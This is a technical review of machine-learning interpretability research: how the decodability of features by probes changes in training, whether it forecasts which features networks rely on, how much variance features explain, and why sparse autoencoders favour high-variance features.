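A low score shows only that this kind of probe, with this much data, could not recover the feature from this layer. If a nonlinear probe succeeds on the same activations, the feature is present in another form. If that fails too, either the feature is missing or the probe is still too weak. We can be certain the feature is absent only if inputs that differ in the feature produce exactly the same activations, because then no probe, and no later layer that depends only on those activations, could tell them apart.

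## How does decodability change during training, and does it foretell preference?

Researchers can fit a probe to a network at any point in its training, even before the first step. Hermann and Lampinen did this to find out how training changes decodability, and whether the network ends up preferring the features that are easiest to decode at the start. If so, researchers could use little compute to predict which features a trained network will rely on, by probing it before training.

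### Before training

They used two architectures, AlexNet and ResNet-50, and two sets of images. The first set, Trifeature, contains the coloured, textured shapes described earlier. In the second, Navon, each image shows a large letter made of small copies of a different letter, such as an H made of small Ts. The large letter counts as the shape and the small letter as the texture. Navon has 650 such pairs of letters, each in five positions, for a total of 3,250 images. In the first experiments, the features varied independently, and they trained each network to classify images by one feature.

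In both untrained architectures, colour was the most decodable of the Trifeature properties, followed by shape and then texture. On the Navon images, probes identified both the large and the small letter over 60% of the time from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and about 25% of the time from ResNet-50, where chance is 4.3%. Scores fell in AlexNet's later, fully connected layers, which are narrow. This fits Kutluozen and colleagues' finding that a random network must be wide enough for a linear probe to recover a feature from it.

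### Enhancement and suppression

Training made the target feature (the one the network had to report) more decodable than in the untrained network, unless it was already 100% decodable. Hermann and Lampinen call this enhancement. The other features became less decodable, which they call suppression, but stayed above chance. Colour is therefore less decodable from a network trained to report shape than from an untrained one, even though the task did not require discarding colour.

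A feature can be a fairly good indicator of the label without becoming any easier to decode during training. In one experiment, a second feature matched the target with a probability between 0.1, which is no correlation for ten possible values, and 0.9. At 0.5, for example, half the triangles were red and the rest had some other colour. The second feature's decodability mostly stayed at its untrained level or fell below it. The probability of a match made little difference until it reached 0.9, where decodability rose slightly above the untrained level.

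*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) describes a similar pair of processes in networks that learn shortcuts. It found that these networks encode the spurious feature mostly in earlier blocks of layers and forget the core feature mostly in later ones, though neither process is confined to a single layer.

### When two features are redundant

Hermann and Lampinen then made pairs of features perfectly correlated, so that either one was enough to predict the label. They fitted the probes on images in which the features were independent, because otherwise a probe for shape could have scored well by reading colour.

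After training, one feature of the pair was always much more decodable than the other. In both architectures, colour was more decodable than shape, and shape more than texture, which is the same order as before training. Training sometimes made the less decodable feature harder to decode, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

This evidence for the forecast is suggestive but limited, because it covers only two pairs of features, and random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. The image experiments also measured which feature was more decodable after training, not which one the outputs followed. The conflict tests by Scimeca and colleagues partly fill this gap, since their networks followed colour over shape when both were perfect predictors.

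### A hard feature against an easy one

In a second set of experiments, Hermann and Lampinen measured reliance directly, using 32-digit binary strings instead of images. Half of each string carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other half carried a hard feature, the exclusive or (XOR) of two of its digits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and which no linear function can compute. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the easy feature's match rate varied from 50% to 100%. They trained a five-layer network on 256 strings and measured its reliance on each feature with test strings in which the other feature was uninformative.

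When the easy feature had low predictivity, the network relied on the hard one, so it was able to learn XOR from this amount of data. But it already preferred the easy feature when that feature's predictivity was only 0.8. An ideal classifier would not have done so. The two features match the label independently, so when they disagree, the hard one is right with probability

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 0.69$$

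The best policy is to always follow the hard feature, which gives 90% accuracy, compared with 80% for the easy one. The network trained with full batches, which Li and colleagues argue favour shortcuts, so small batches might have moved the switching point.

The supplement to Hermann and Lampinen's paper shows how a preference develops when the easy feature has a predictivity of 0.65. Before training, a probe could decode the easy feature about 75% of the time, and the hard feature only at chance. The network learned the easy feature first, and both its decodability and the network's reliance on it rose sharply. Then the network began to learn the hard feature, and the easy one declined, though not to chance. Even at the end, the network used the hard feature less than 80% of the time. In this case, the feature that was more decodable before training was the one the network learned first,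 but not the one it relied on most at the end.

When the network preferred the easy feature, probes could barely recover the hard one from the last hidden layer. Hermann and Lampinen also tried probes with a hidden layer of 64 units and gave them 2,048 examples, in case linear probes were too weak for an XOR, but these did only slightly better.

A likely reason is that the network had stored the digits only imprecisely and had not combined them. A probe could read a single digit about 80% of the time, even from the half of the string that the task did not require. If a probe reads each of the two XOR digits with 80% accuracy and the errors are independent, it gets the XOR right when both readings are right or both are wrong, which is $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the time. The information was probably still in the activations, since different strings almost certainly produced different ones,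 but a probe of that size, trained on that many examples, couldn't extract it.

### Forecasting what a pretrained model will use

Most language models start from pretrained weights, so it is natural to use what a model can extract after pretraining to predict what it will use after fine-tuning. Research on this produced two findings that seemed to conflict. Probes could recover who does what to whom from BERT with over 90% accuracy, yet a fine-tuned BERT treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences share all their words.

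Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that the outcome depends on two quantities. The first is how easily the model can extract the target feature $t$, which defines the task, compared with the spurious feature $s$. They measured this with Voita and Titov's description length (MDL), where a shorter code means an easier feature:

$$\text{relative extractability} = \frac{\text{MDL}(s)}{\text{MDL}(t)}$$

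A value above 1 means the target is the easier of the two. The second quantity, the evidence against the spurious feature, is the share of training examples that have $s$ but not $t$. These examples contradict a rule based on $s$.

They first trained a small recurrent network from scratch on sequences of ten numbers, where the spurious feature was whether the number 2 appeared. When the target was whether the number 1 appeared, which is about as easy as the spurious feature, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples were counterexamples. When the target was whether the first number equalled the last, the target's description length was over a thousand times that of the spurious feature, and the network kept following the spurious feature even when a large share of the examples contradicted it.

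Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned five language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 datasets with different pairs of features. In one dataset, the target feature is whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature is whether the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" has only the spurious feature, so it is a counterexample. For each dataset, they found the smallest share of counterexamples, from 0% to 50%, at which the model was practically perfect.

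Models needed fewer counterexamples when the target feature was easier to extract relative to the spurious one. The rank correlation between relative extractability and the number of counterexamples needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5, −0.58 for a network built on GloVe word vectors and −0.50 for GPT-2. The squares of these correlations show that relative extractability accounts for about two thirds of the variation in rank for BERT, but only a quarter for GPT-2. The target's extractability alone predicted the number of counterexamples poorly. For RoBERTa, the spurious feature's extractability alone predicted it almost as well as relative extractability did (−0.73). When the target was easier to extract than the spurious feature, models could learn the right rule without any counterexamples.

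This is good evidence that preference can be forecast, but not quite that it can be forecast from decodability. Lovering and colleagues let all the model's weights change while they measured description length, so they measured how readily the model learns each feature when no other feature competes with it. That is closer to availability than to what a probe reads from frozen activations. The difference matters because, in the Qwen3-1.7B study, a feature's strength for probes only moderately predicted its strength in fine-tuning. Lovering and colleagues also say they have not shown extractability to be the cause. They suggest testing this by training a model on another task that makes a feature easier to extract, then checking whether the fine-tuned model uses that feature more.

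*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa models on sentences that a grammatical rule and a surface rule classified equally well. The models acquired grammatical features early in pretraining, but preferred them to surface features only after far more data. An absolute measure of decodability would miss this, but the relative measure accounts for it, since a grammatical feature can be easy to extract and still be harder to extract than the surface feature it competes with. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) makes the same kind of comparison when it defines a spurious feature as harmful if its correlation with the label makes the task easier for that particular model.

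### The same forecast under reinforcement learning

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested whether the pattern holds when a model learns from rewards instead of labels. They had GPT-2 continue the openings of film reviews. They rewarded it for a positive continuation if the opening contained the target feature and for a negative one otherwise, using another model to score the sentiment. They planted the features by adding or changing a few characters at the start of the text.

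| Target feature | Spurious feature | Relative extractability | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Dash at the start | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating out of ten | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | "A" at the start | 0.65 | 1% |
| Dollar sign (second symbol) | Hash sign (first symbol) | 1.33 | None |
| Dollar sign (first symbol) | Hash sign (second symbol) | 1.58 | None |
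| Dash at the start | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | None |

The last column gives the share of counterexamples the model needed to earn a high reward on prompts that had only the spurious feature. This share follows extractability exactly. The first and last rows are especially useful to compare because they use the same two features with the roles swapped. The model needed no counterexamples when the dash was the target, but half the training data had to be counterexamples when the dash was the spurious feature.

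The evidence has some weaknesses. It comes from only six tasks, and Cruz and colleagues designed the two extreme ones so that each had a feature that was practically impossible to extract. They also left out runs in which the model failed to earn a high reward on prompts with neither feature.

A model can succeed on prompts with only the spurious feature without having learned the target, for example by always writing negative continuations. This seems to be roughly what happened in the space-counting task. At 50% counterexamples, the reward fell sharply on prompts with both features, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to behave as if the target were never present. Results on prompts with only the target feature were mixed.

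No one appears to have directly replicated either study in 2025 or 2026. Other work supports weaker versions of the forecast. *MultiContrievers* (2024) describes an earlier finding that the extractability of gender in language models predicts gender bias in tasks such as classifying biographies. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an earlier finding that three probing scores predicted, with less error than random features, how well models would perform after fine-tuning on each of six language tasks. But predicting performance is different from predicting which feature a model will rely on.

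### Simple and complex features in an ImageNet network

These studies all chose their features in advance. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, instead extracted 10,000 features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They looked for directions in the layer before the output that can be summed, with non-negative weights, to approximate the layer's activations for any image. A feature's value for an image is the weight on its direction. Once the network is fixed, each feature is still a function of the input alone, although the network determines which function.

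They measured how complex each feature is by how late in the network a linear probe can read it. Let $f_\ell(x)$ be the activations of layer $\ell$ and $z$ the feature's value. The complexity is

$$K(z, x) = 1 - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{\ell=1}^{n} I_{\mathcal{V}}\big(f_\ell(x) \to z\big)$$

where $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ is Xu and colleagues' usable information, which for these linear probes is the feature's variance times the probe's $R^2$. As an invented example, take a network with four layers and two features with a variance of 1. If the probes' $R^2$ for the first feature is 0.8, 0.9, 1 and 1, its complexity is 1 − 0.925 = 0.075. If it is 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 for the second, its complexity is 0.65.

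The simplest features responded to lines, blurred backgrounds, watermarks and colours such as those of grass and sky. The most complex included ones for whiskers, insect legs and ears. Simple features mostly reached the last layers through ResNet's residual connections, which add a block's input to its output and so let information skip the block's computation. The network built up the complex features gradually.

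Fel and colleagues scored when a feature appears in a similar way, averaging over epochs instead of layers. This score's correlation with complexity was close to 0.5, so features that take more layers to compute also tend to become readable later in training.

Fel and colleagues then compared complexity with importance, meaning the average size of a feature's contribution to the score of a class. This is easy to compute in the last layer before the output because each score there is a weighted sum of the feature values. The important features were not particularly simple after the first epoch, but they were by epoch 90. The average complexity of all features rose early in training and then levelled off, but the complexity of the most important 1% fell, as though the network were moving them into earlier layers, which Fel and colleagues compare to sedimentation.

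If features become simpler because they are important, then the simplicity of a trained network's important features doesn't show that the network relies on them because they are simple. Part of the trend may also come from how complexity is measured. The complexity score rests on the assumption that each layer makes a feature as linearly readable as it can. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that this is false early in training, when the score can make a feature look more complex than it needs to be. Higher variance in a feature also lowers its complexity score and usually raises its importance score. Fel and colleagues expect variances near 1, but where that fails, simple features will look more important than they should.

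Complex features together also matter more than their individual importance suggests. Removing the most complex ones step by step noticeably lowered the network's accuracy.

### Following features through training

More recent studies track how features develop across many checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training). Chen and Bonner (2026), in *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation*, measured when each principal component of a trained ResNet-50 emerged. The principal components are the directions along which the network's activations vary most. The components with the most variance were almost fully developed after one epoch, while some with little variance kept changing until the last epochs. Individual neurons showed no such order.

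For language models, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used a crosscoder, a model that rewrites the activations of many checkpoints as combinations of one shared set of features:

$$\hat{a}^{\theta}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, W_i^{\theta} + b^{\theta}$$

Here $\hat{a}^{\theta}(x)$ approximates the activations of checkpoint $\theta$ for input $x$, and $b^{\theta}$ is a constant. The feature value $f_i(x)$ is the same for all checkpoints, and it is zero for most features on any given input. The direction $W_i^{\theta}$ can differ between checkpoints, and its length shows how strongly the feature is present in that checkpoint. Fitting a separate dictionary of features to each checkpoint would make it hard to follow a feature through time because, as *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes, separately trained dictionaries learn partly different features.

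Ge and colleagues applied this method to 32 checkpoints of Pythia, a family of language models trained for 143,000 steps. To check that length is a good measure, they fitted linear probes to each checkpoint. The probes' error fell as length rose, with an average correlation of −0.87, so length is nearly a measure of decodability for these features. Some features were present in the randomly initialized network and slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Features that respond to the previous word appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and features that help the model continue a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

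More complex features tended to peak later, as in Fel and colleagues' image network, but the correlation was only 0.31, which accounts for under 10% of the variation in timing. The complexity ratings also came from a language model, which rated 100 features. Forecasts from an untrained language model are probably limited because most of the features that will matter are barely decodable before step 1,000, which leaves little to rank them by.

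Decodability alone doesn't show when a feature starts to affect the output. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, estimated how much removing a feature would reduce a model's preference for the correct verb form, and compared this effect across checkpoints:

$$r_c = \frac{|\text{effect at checkpoint } c|}{\sum_{c'} |\text{effect at checkpoint } c'|}$$

In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. Accuracy then stayed stable up to 286 billion tokens, but the features behind it continued to change. A feature for the singular noun "woman" had 55% of its total effect at 1 billion tokens, 10% at 4 billion and 34% at 286 billion. A feature for prepositions had 99% of its effect at 286 billion. These shares show when a feature had its effect but not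 how large the effect was, so a feature with a 99% share could still matter less than the others.

### Where the forecast fails

Decodability before training seems to predict which of two features a network will learn first. It predicts the final preference less reliably, because that preference also depends on predictivity. For example, the XOR feature overtook an easy feature with a predictivity of 0.65.

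The forecast also depends on the initial weights. In *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level using Conditional Independence*, Penzel, Reimers and colleagues (2022) trained the same architecture to recognise melanoma, once from scratch and once from weights pretrained on ImageNet, and the two networks ended up using different features. Probing a randomly initialised network would therefore be a poor guide to which features a pretrained copy will use.

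Even with the right starting weights, probe accuracy can't rank two features that both score 100%, as many do in a wide random network. Description length might still separate them. Comparing features in pairs can also miss a shortcut that a network learns only after another shortcut, as in Lim and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment.

How much fine-tuning strengthens a shortcut can also depend on the data. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) examined medical vision models that might use a patient's age as a shortcut for eye disease. On a small dataset in which age and disease were entangled, fine-tuning left overall performance about the same but more than doubled the drop in performance when eyes were matched for age. On a larger dataset, fine-tuning improved performance substantially and the drop from age matching hardly changed. The datasets differed in both size and entanglement, so either could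 be the reason for the different results. Measuring only the frozen model would not have revealed this difference.

A model's behaviour can change while the decodability of its input stays nearly the same. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared language models before and after post-training (the training that turns a raw model into an assistant) on judgments about who wrote a text. Probes fitted to the original model still worked on the post-trained one at the positions of the text, but less well at the position where the model forms its answer. From the middle layers onward, copying the activations that follow the text from one version into the other also transferred the change in behaviour. A forecast based only on how the model represents the text would have missed this change, because post-training had mostly affected how the model later used the information.

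## How much of a representation does a feature account for?

A linear probe can recover a feature perfectly from activations that vary almost entirely for other reasons. We can measure how much of the variation is associated with the feature by regressing the activations on the feature instead.

### Predicting activations from a feature

Write $\phi(I)$ for the activations that an input $I$ produces in some layer, after subtracting the layer's average activations. Lampinen and colleagues find the linear map $W_f$ that best predicts $\phi(I)$ from the feature's value $f(I)$ on one set of inputs, then measure the prediction error on another set. The variance explained is

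$$R^2_f = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W_f f(I) - \phi(I)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(I)\rVert^2}$$

A score of 1 means that the feature's value completely determines the activations, and 0 means that knowing it doesn't help predict them. The score can be slightly negative if the fit doesn't carry over to new inputs.

For a feature with two values, the best prediction is the average pattern of activations for each value. If the two averages differ by a vector $\mathbf{d}$, and the feature is present in a share $p$ of the inputs, then

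$$R^2_f = \frac{p(1-p)\,\lVert \mathbf{d} \rVert^2}{\text{total variance}}$$

A probe can ignore activations that don't help it, but $R^2$ includes the variation in every activation. Adding noisy units to a layer would lower every feature's $R^2$ but leave a well-fitted probe about as accurate as before. Probes can also read any number of independent features from the same layer with 100% accuracy, whereas the features' shares of the variance can't add up to more than 100%.

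### An easy feature and a hard one

A feature's small share of a representation is surprising only if the feature matters as much to the output as features with larger shares. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained networks to compute several independent features at once, each with its own output.

In the basic experiment, the inputs are lists of binary digits. The easy feature is the value of one digit, which the main experiments repeat four times so that both features involve four digits. The hard feature is whether the number of 1s among four other digits is odd. The remaining digits are noise. The network has four hidden layers, with 64 units in the last. In each of ten runs, it learned to output both features perfectly on new inputs.

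In this network's last hidden layer, as mentioned earlier, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%. The network computes both outputs as weighted sums of the same 64 activations, so a difference in how it reads out the two features can't explain the gap.

The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, but the variance explained by that feature kept growing long afterwards, and grew fastest while the network was learning the hard feature. In the run that Lampinen and colleagues examined unit by unit, the units that came to vary most with the hard feature were the ones that had varied most with the easy feature early on. Most of them still responded more to the easy feature at the end.

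A feature's share ($R^2$) also depends on the other features the network is trained to output, so it isn't a fixed property of the feature and the architecture. In networks trained on four features, adding easy features reduced the shares of the others, while adding hard features increased the shares of simpler ones.

### Learning order and multiple encodings

Lampinen and colleagues tested two explanations for the gap. One is that the network learns the easy feature first, and this constrains how it represents the hard one. When they trained a network on the hard feature alone before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more variance. Training on the easy feature first made little difference, since the network learns it first anyway.

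The other explanation is that a nonlinear feature can be encoded in several ways, and $R^2$ misses much of the variation that goes into encoding it. The XOR of two digits, $X$ and $Y$, is a small example. A network could compute it with one unit for "only $X$" and another for "only $Y$", or with one for "at least one" and another for "not both":

| $X$ | $Y$ | Only $X$ | Only $Y$ | At least one | Not both | XOR |
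|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output layer can read XOR from either pair by adding the two units (and subtracting 1 for the second pair). But the pairs are not linear transformations of each other. "Only $X$" and "only $Y$" distinguish the two middle rows and treat the outer rows as the same, while "at least one" and "not both" distinguish only the outer rows.

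If the four rows are equally common, each unit has a variance of 0.1875, for a total of 0.375 per pair. With either pair, the average patterns for XOR = 0 and XOR = 1 differ by 0.5 on both units, so $\lVert \mathbf{d} \rVert^2 = 0.5$ and

$$R^2_{\text{XOR}} = \frac{0.25 \times 0.5}{0.375} = \frac{1}{3}$$

XOR thus explains only a third of the variance in a layer that does nothing except compute XOR. Two units that both copied the same digit would give that digit an $R^2$ of 1.

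To allow for this, Lampinen and colleagues measured how much variance the 16 possible combinations of the hard feature's four digits explain together. Any function of those four digits is a linear function of the 16 combinations, so the measure includes every encoding that depends only on those digits. When the network learned both features at the same time, the gap remained large even by this measure. When it learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature explained slightly more variance than the easy one.

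Learning order and multiple encodings together therefore seem to account for the gap. However, the new measure probably overestimates how much variance the hard feature explains, because it also counts traces of the four digits that the network doesn't use. In an untrained network, the 16 combinations already explained more variance than the easy feature did.

### Prevalence, position and number of values

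A feature's frequency, as well as its complexity, affects how much variance it explains. In a similar experiment, Lampinen and colleagues made some features present in half of the examples and others in only 10%. The rarer features explained less variance than common ones of the same difficulty, although the network's outputs were perfectly accurate for all of them. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that common features get more gradient updates, so the network learns them earlier.

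Part of this result follows from the variance formula, whose factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for a feature present half the time and 0.09 for one present 10% of the time. Even if both features moved the activations equally far, the rarer one would explain only 36% as much variance. Comparing the lengths of the difference vectors would separate this effect of the formula from any effect of learning.

They also trained transformers to read a string of letters and then report eight of its features, one after another. Features reported earlier generally explained more variance in the layer just before the output. The order was random for each of 128 datasets, so this isn't because the easier features came first. Order had little effect in the encoder, which reads the input.

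In English sentences, a noun's identity explained far more variance near the output than whether the noun was singular or plural. Whether a sentence was positive, neutral or negative explained more than whether it was in the past or present tense. Lampinen and colleagues attribute these differences to the number of values each feature can take, since each value has its own output. Some of the difference would arise anyway. If the average patterns for all of a feature's values are equally far apart, a feature with many values explains up to twice as much variance as one with two.

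Other choices mattered less, except for the combination of dropout and optimiser. Deeper networks had larger gaps between easy and hard features, and width had little effect. Without dropout, which switches off random units during training, every optimiser that Lampinen and colleagues tried gave a large gap in favour of the easy feature. With moderate dropout, Adam and several other common optimisers ended with a slight bias towards the hard feature, while plain gradient descent and AdaGrad still favoured the easy one. The reversal appeared only at the very end of training. The easy feature still explained more variance when the network was already 90–95% accurate on the hard one.

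Transformers trained on letter strings kept roughly the same biases with dropout. *Representation biases*, a 2025 perspective paper by Lampinen and colleagues, later reported that the biases generally persist across optimisers and with dropout. This claim is a little too strong for the small networks, but probably right for ordinary training, which rarely continues until nothing changes. The direction of the bias also varies between architectures trained on images.

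### What the gap does to later analysis and learning

Researchers often simplify a layer, or plot it in two dimensions, by keeping only its top principal components. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two components of the basic network's last hidden layer, the network's accuracy on the easy feature was still perfect, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

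A plot of the top two components shows two clusters, separated by the easy feature, and does not show the hard one. In networks with more easy features, the hard feature appeared in later components, from the third with one easy feature to the sixth with four. A model that uses hundreds of features could easily have important ones that such a plot would not show.

The gap also affects how large an edit must be to change the output. Lampinen and colleagues added or subtracted multiples of a feature's difference vector $\mathbf{d}$. They could flip the network's answer about the easy feature on every input without changing any answer about the hard one. The same worked for the hard feature, and only extremely large edits, much larger than needed to flip its answers, also changed answers about the easy one.

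When both features are present half the time, the squared length of a feature's vector $\mathbf{d}$ is proportional to the variance that feature explains. A tenfold gap in variance therefore makes the hard feature's vector about $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times shorter. The output weights compensate with a steeper response along that vector.

High variance also makes a feature more available to a new model trained on a frozen representation. Lampinen and colleagues froze some of these networks and trained new classifiers on their activations, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were weak predictors, the classifiers relied on them about equally. As the features became more predictive, linear and nonlinear classifiers alike increasingly favoured the easy one. In the Qwen3-1.7B study, probes likewise followed whichever feature moved the activations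 more.

### Variance and function in language models

The basic network is tiny, and its features are artificial. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) compared variance with function in six language models. He measured function by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next word. He studied directions in the activations, and these directions may not correspond to any nameable feature.

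In the last layer of GPT-2 small, two directions carry 90% of the variance. Removing the variation along them had practically no effect on an example passage. Keeping only the 32 directions with the most variance raised perplexity from 29.3 to 269. Quemy also pushed the activations a fixed distance along various directions and measured how far the model's predictions moved:

| Directions | Average change in predictions (nats) |
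|---|---|
| Eight with the most variance | 0.12 |
| Eight random ones | 0.56 |
| Eight to which predictions are most sensitive | 6.0 |

The directions with the most variance thus had less effect than random ones, but this mismatch depends on the model. In the last layers of Pythia and Qwen models, variance is spread over many directions, and choosing 32 directions by variance preserved predictions slightly better than choosing them by their effect on the output scores. All six models needed 70–90% of their dimensions to stay within 5% of their normal perplexity.

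*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) proposes a simple formula for how much a direction matters:

$$\text{importance} = \text{variance} \times \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is how strongly the output responds to a change of a given size. This fits the basic network well, since its hard feature has low variance and high sensitivity. The paper also reports that sensitivity in GPT-2 is roughly uniform while variance is concentrated, and concludes that importance is spread widely. That doesn't follow, because the product of a uniform quantity and a concentrated one is concentrated. Quemy's measurements offer a better explanation, since sensitivity there differed about fiftyfold between the most sensitive directions and those with the most variance.

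### Do sparse autoencoders inherit the bias?

A sparse autoencoder is a model that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few learned directions, chosen from a large dictionary. Researchers use these directions as candidate features when they don't know in advance what a network represents. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

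where $x$ is the list of activations, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, $z$ lists how strongly each direction is active and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on using many directions. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the reconstruction error favours features with high variance. In their basic network, leaving out the easy feature would add over 50% of the total variance to the error, and leaving out the hard one would add about 5%. An autoencoder with limited capacity could therefore omit features that the network depends on.

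#### Tests with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoencoders recover features from data whose true features are known. They made each data point, a list of 100 numbers, by adding together about 20 features from a dictionary of 3,200. Some features were about 20,000 times as common as others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active directions per input, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

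This fits the concern, since features that are active more often contribute more variance here. But the rarest features appeared only about three times in a million examples, so the autoencoders may have had too few chances to learn them. Another version of the test suggests that unequal variance isn't the only problem. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, another type of autoencoder, recovered 3 of the 3,200 despite explaining about two thirds of the variance.

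*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found a similar gap between reconstruction and feature quality in larger synthetic data with correlated, hierarchical features. One type of autoencoder improved its reconstruction by fitting noise from overlapping features, without learning the true ones. A high score for variance explained is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

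#### Tests on real activations

Real language models provide an extreme case of unequal variance. A few units take enormous values at a few tokens, which helps control where the model directs its attention. As a result, the first principal component can carry up to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show how this distorts the usual score. If an autoencoder reconstructs the first component almost perfectly, then

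$$\text{share of the rest left unexplained} \approx \frac{\text{share of the total left unexplained}}{1 - w_1}$$

where $w_1$ is the first component's share of the variance. Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside the first component, about 890 times the reported error.

The high-variance first component also used up the autoencoders' capacity. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active directions in autoencoders for three models were at least partly aligned with it. Delisle and Tan removed the component before training and added it back to the reconstruction. The error on the other components fell by 33.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B, but by 0.8% to 4.9% for the other models. So in most models, the first component inflated the score much more than it prevented the autoencoder from capturing the other components.

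The correction had a larger effect on which directions looked important. Delisle and Tan ranked directions by how much removing each one from the reconstruction harmed the model's predictions. Before the correction, 47 of the top 50 directions in GPT-2 had no close match in a second autoencoder trained from a different random start. In the affected models, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 had a match after the correction.

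*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar competition in autoencoders for Evo 1, a model of DNA sequences. Only the directions with the largest responses to an input count as active, and 71% of the directions were never active, even after the researchers had subtracted the average activations. The directions that survived had a median variance 2.9 times that of the others. Some low-variance directions also survived, by responding strongly to inputs where the dominant ones were weak.

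#### Equalising the variance

If unequal variance is the problem, equalising it should help. Whitening does this by rotating the activations onto their principal components and dividing each component by its standard deviation. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) tested whitening on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*. Probes limited to one of an autoencoder's directions became about 7% more accurate, while variance explained fell by about 5%. Whitening also improved standard autoencoders' scores for removing unwanted correlations and for editing one concept without affecting others, but it didn't significantly change either score for TopK autoencoders.

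This supports the concern only indirectly, because Sarawatula and Klindt converted each reconstruction back to the original scale before computing the error, so high-variance directions still counted for more. The improvement may have come from applying the sparsity penalty to whitened data, or from easier optimisation.

The penalty can also favour simple features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) considers a behaviour, such as reasoning, that comes with a fixed cue, such as the word "wait". The cue occupies one direction, while the rest of the behaviour varies across many. The paper proves that, in an idealised autoencoder, the penalty suppresses the many-dimensional part exponentially as its number of dimensions grows. Equalising variance wouldn't necessarily fix this. The problem resembles the XOR example, where the feature's variance is divided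 among several patterns.

Together, these studies give good evidence that autoencoders favour common and large-scale features. None of them compares two features that the network uses equally, one simple and one complex, which is the case that worried Lampinen and colleagues.

### Is it really a bias?

The network in the basic experiment makes no error, although the word "bias" suggests one. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) accept that the gap in variance reflects real differences between the features and has real effects. They defend the word by arguing that the gap leads researchers to biased conclusions about the system. This seems right, though applying the word to the methods would be clearer. A principal component plot accurately shows where the variance is, but it is a mistake to conclude that everything important is there.

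### Homomorphic encryption

Lampinen and colleagues also describe a much more extreme separation between what a system computes and what its internal states look like. Homomorphic encryption makes it possible to compute with data while it stays encrypted. *nGraph-HE* (2018) defines it by the equation

$$f(x) = D(g(E(x)))$$

where $E$ encrypts, $D$ decrypts, $f$ is the computation one wants and $g$ is a corresponding computation on the encrypted data. Whoever runs $g$ doesn't need the key.

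A toy scheme, far too simple to be secure, shows how this can work. Choose a secret odd number, say 101, and encrypt a bit $m$ as

$$c = m + 2r + 101q$$

where $r$ is a small random whole number and $q$ is a random whole number from a wide range. To decrypt $c$, divide it by 101 and check whether the remainder is odd (1) or even (0). With $r = 3$ and $q = 7$, the bit 1 becomes 714. With $r = 1$ and $q = 4$, the same bit becomes 407. With $r = 2$ and $q = 5$, the bit 0 becomes 509.

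Adding two encrypted bits computes their XOR. For example, 714 + 509 = 1,223, which leaves a remainder of 11 and decrypts to 1, while 714 + 407 = 1,121, which leaves a remainder of 10 and decrypts to 0. Multiplying them computes their AND, so 714 × 407, which leaves a remainder of 21, decrypts to 1.

Across many such numbers, the bits explain almost none of the variance, because nearly all of it comes from $q$. Without the secret, a linear probe for the bits would do no better than chance, even though the computation on them is correct at every step.

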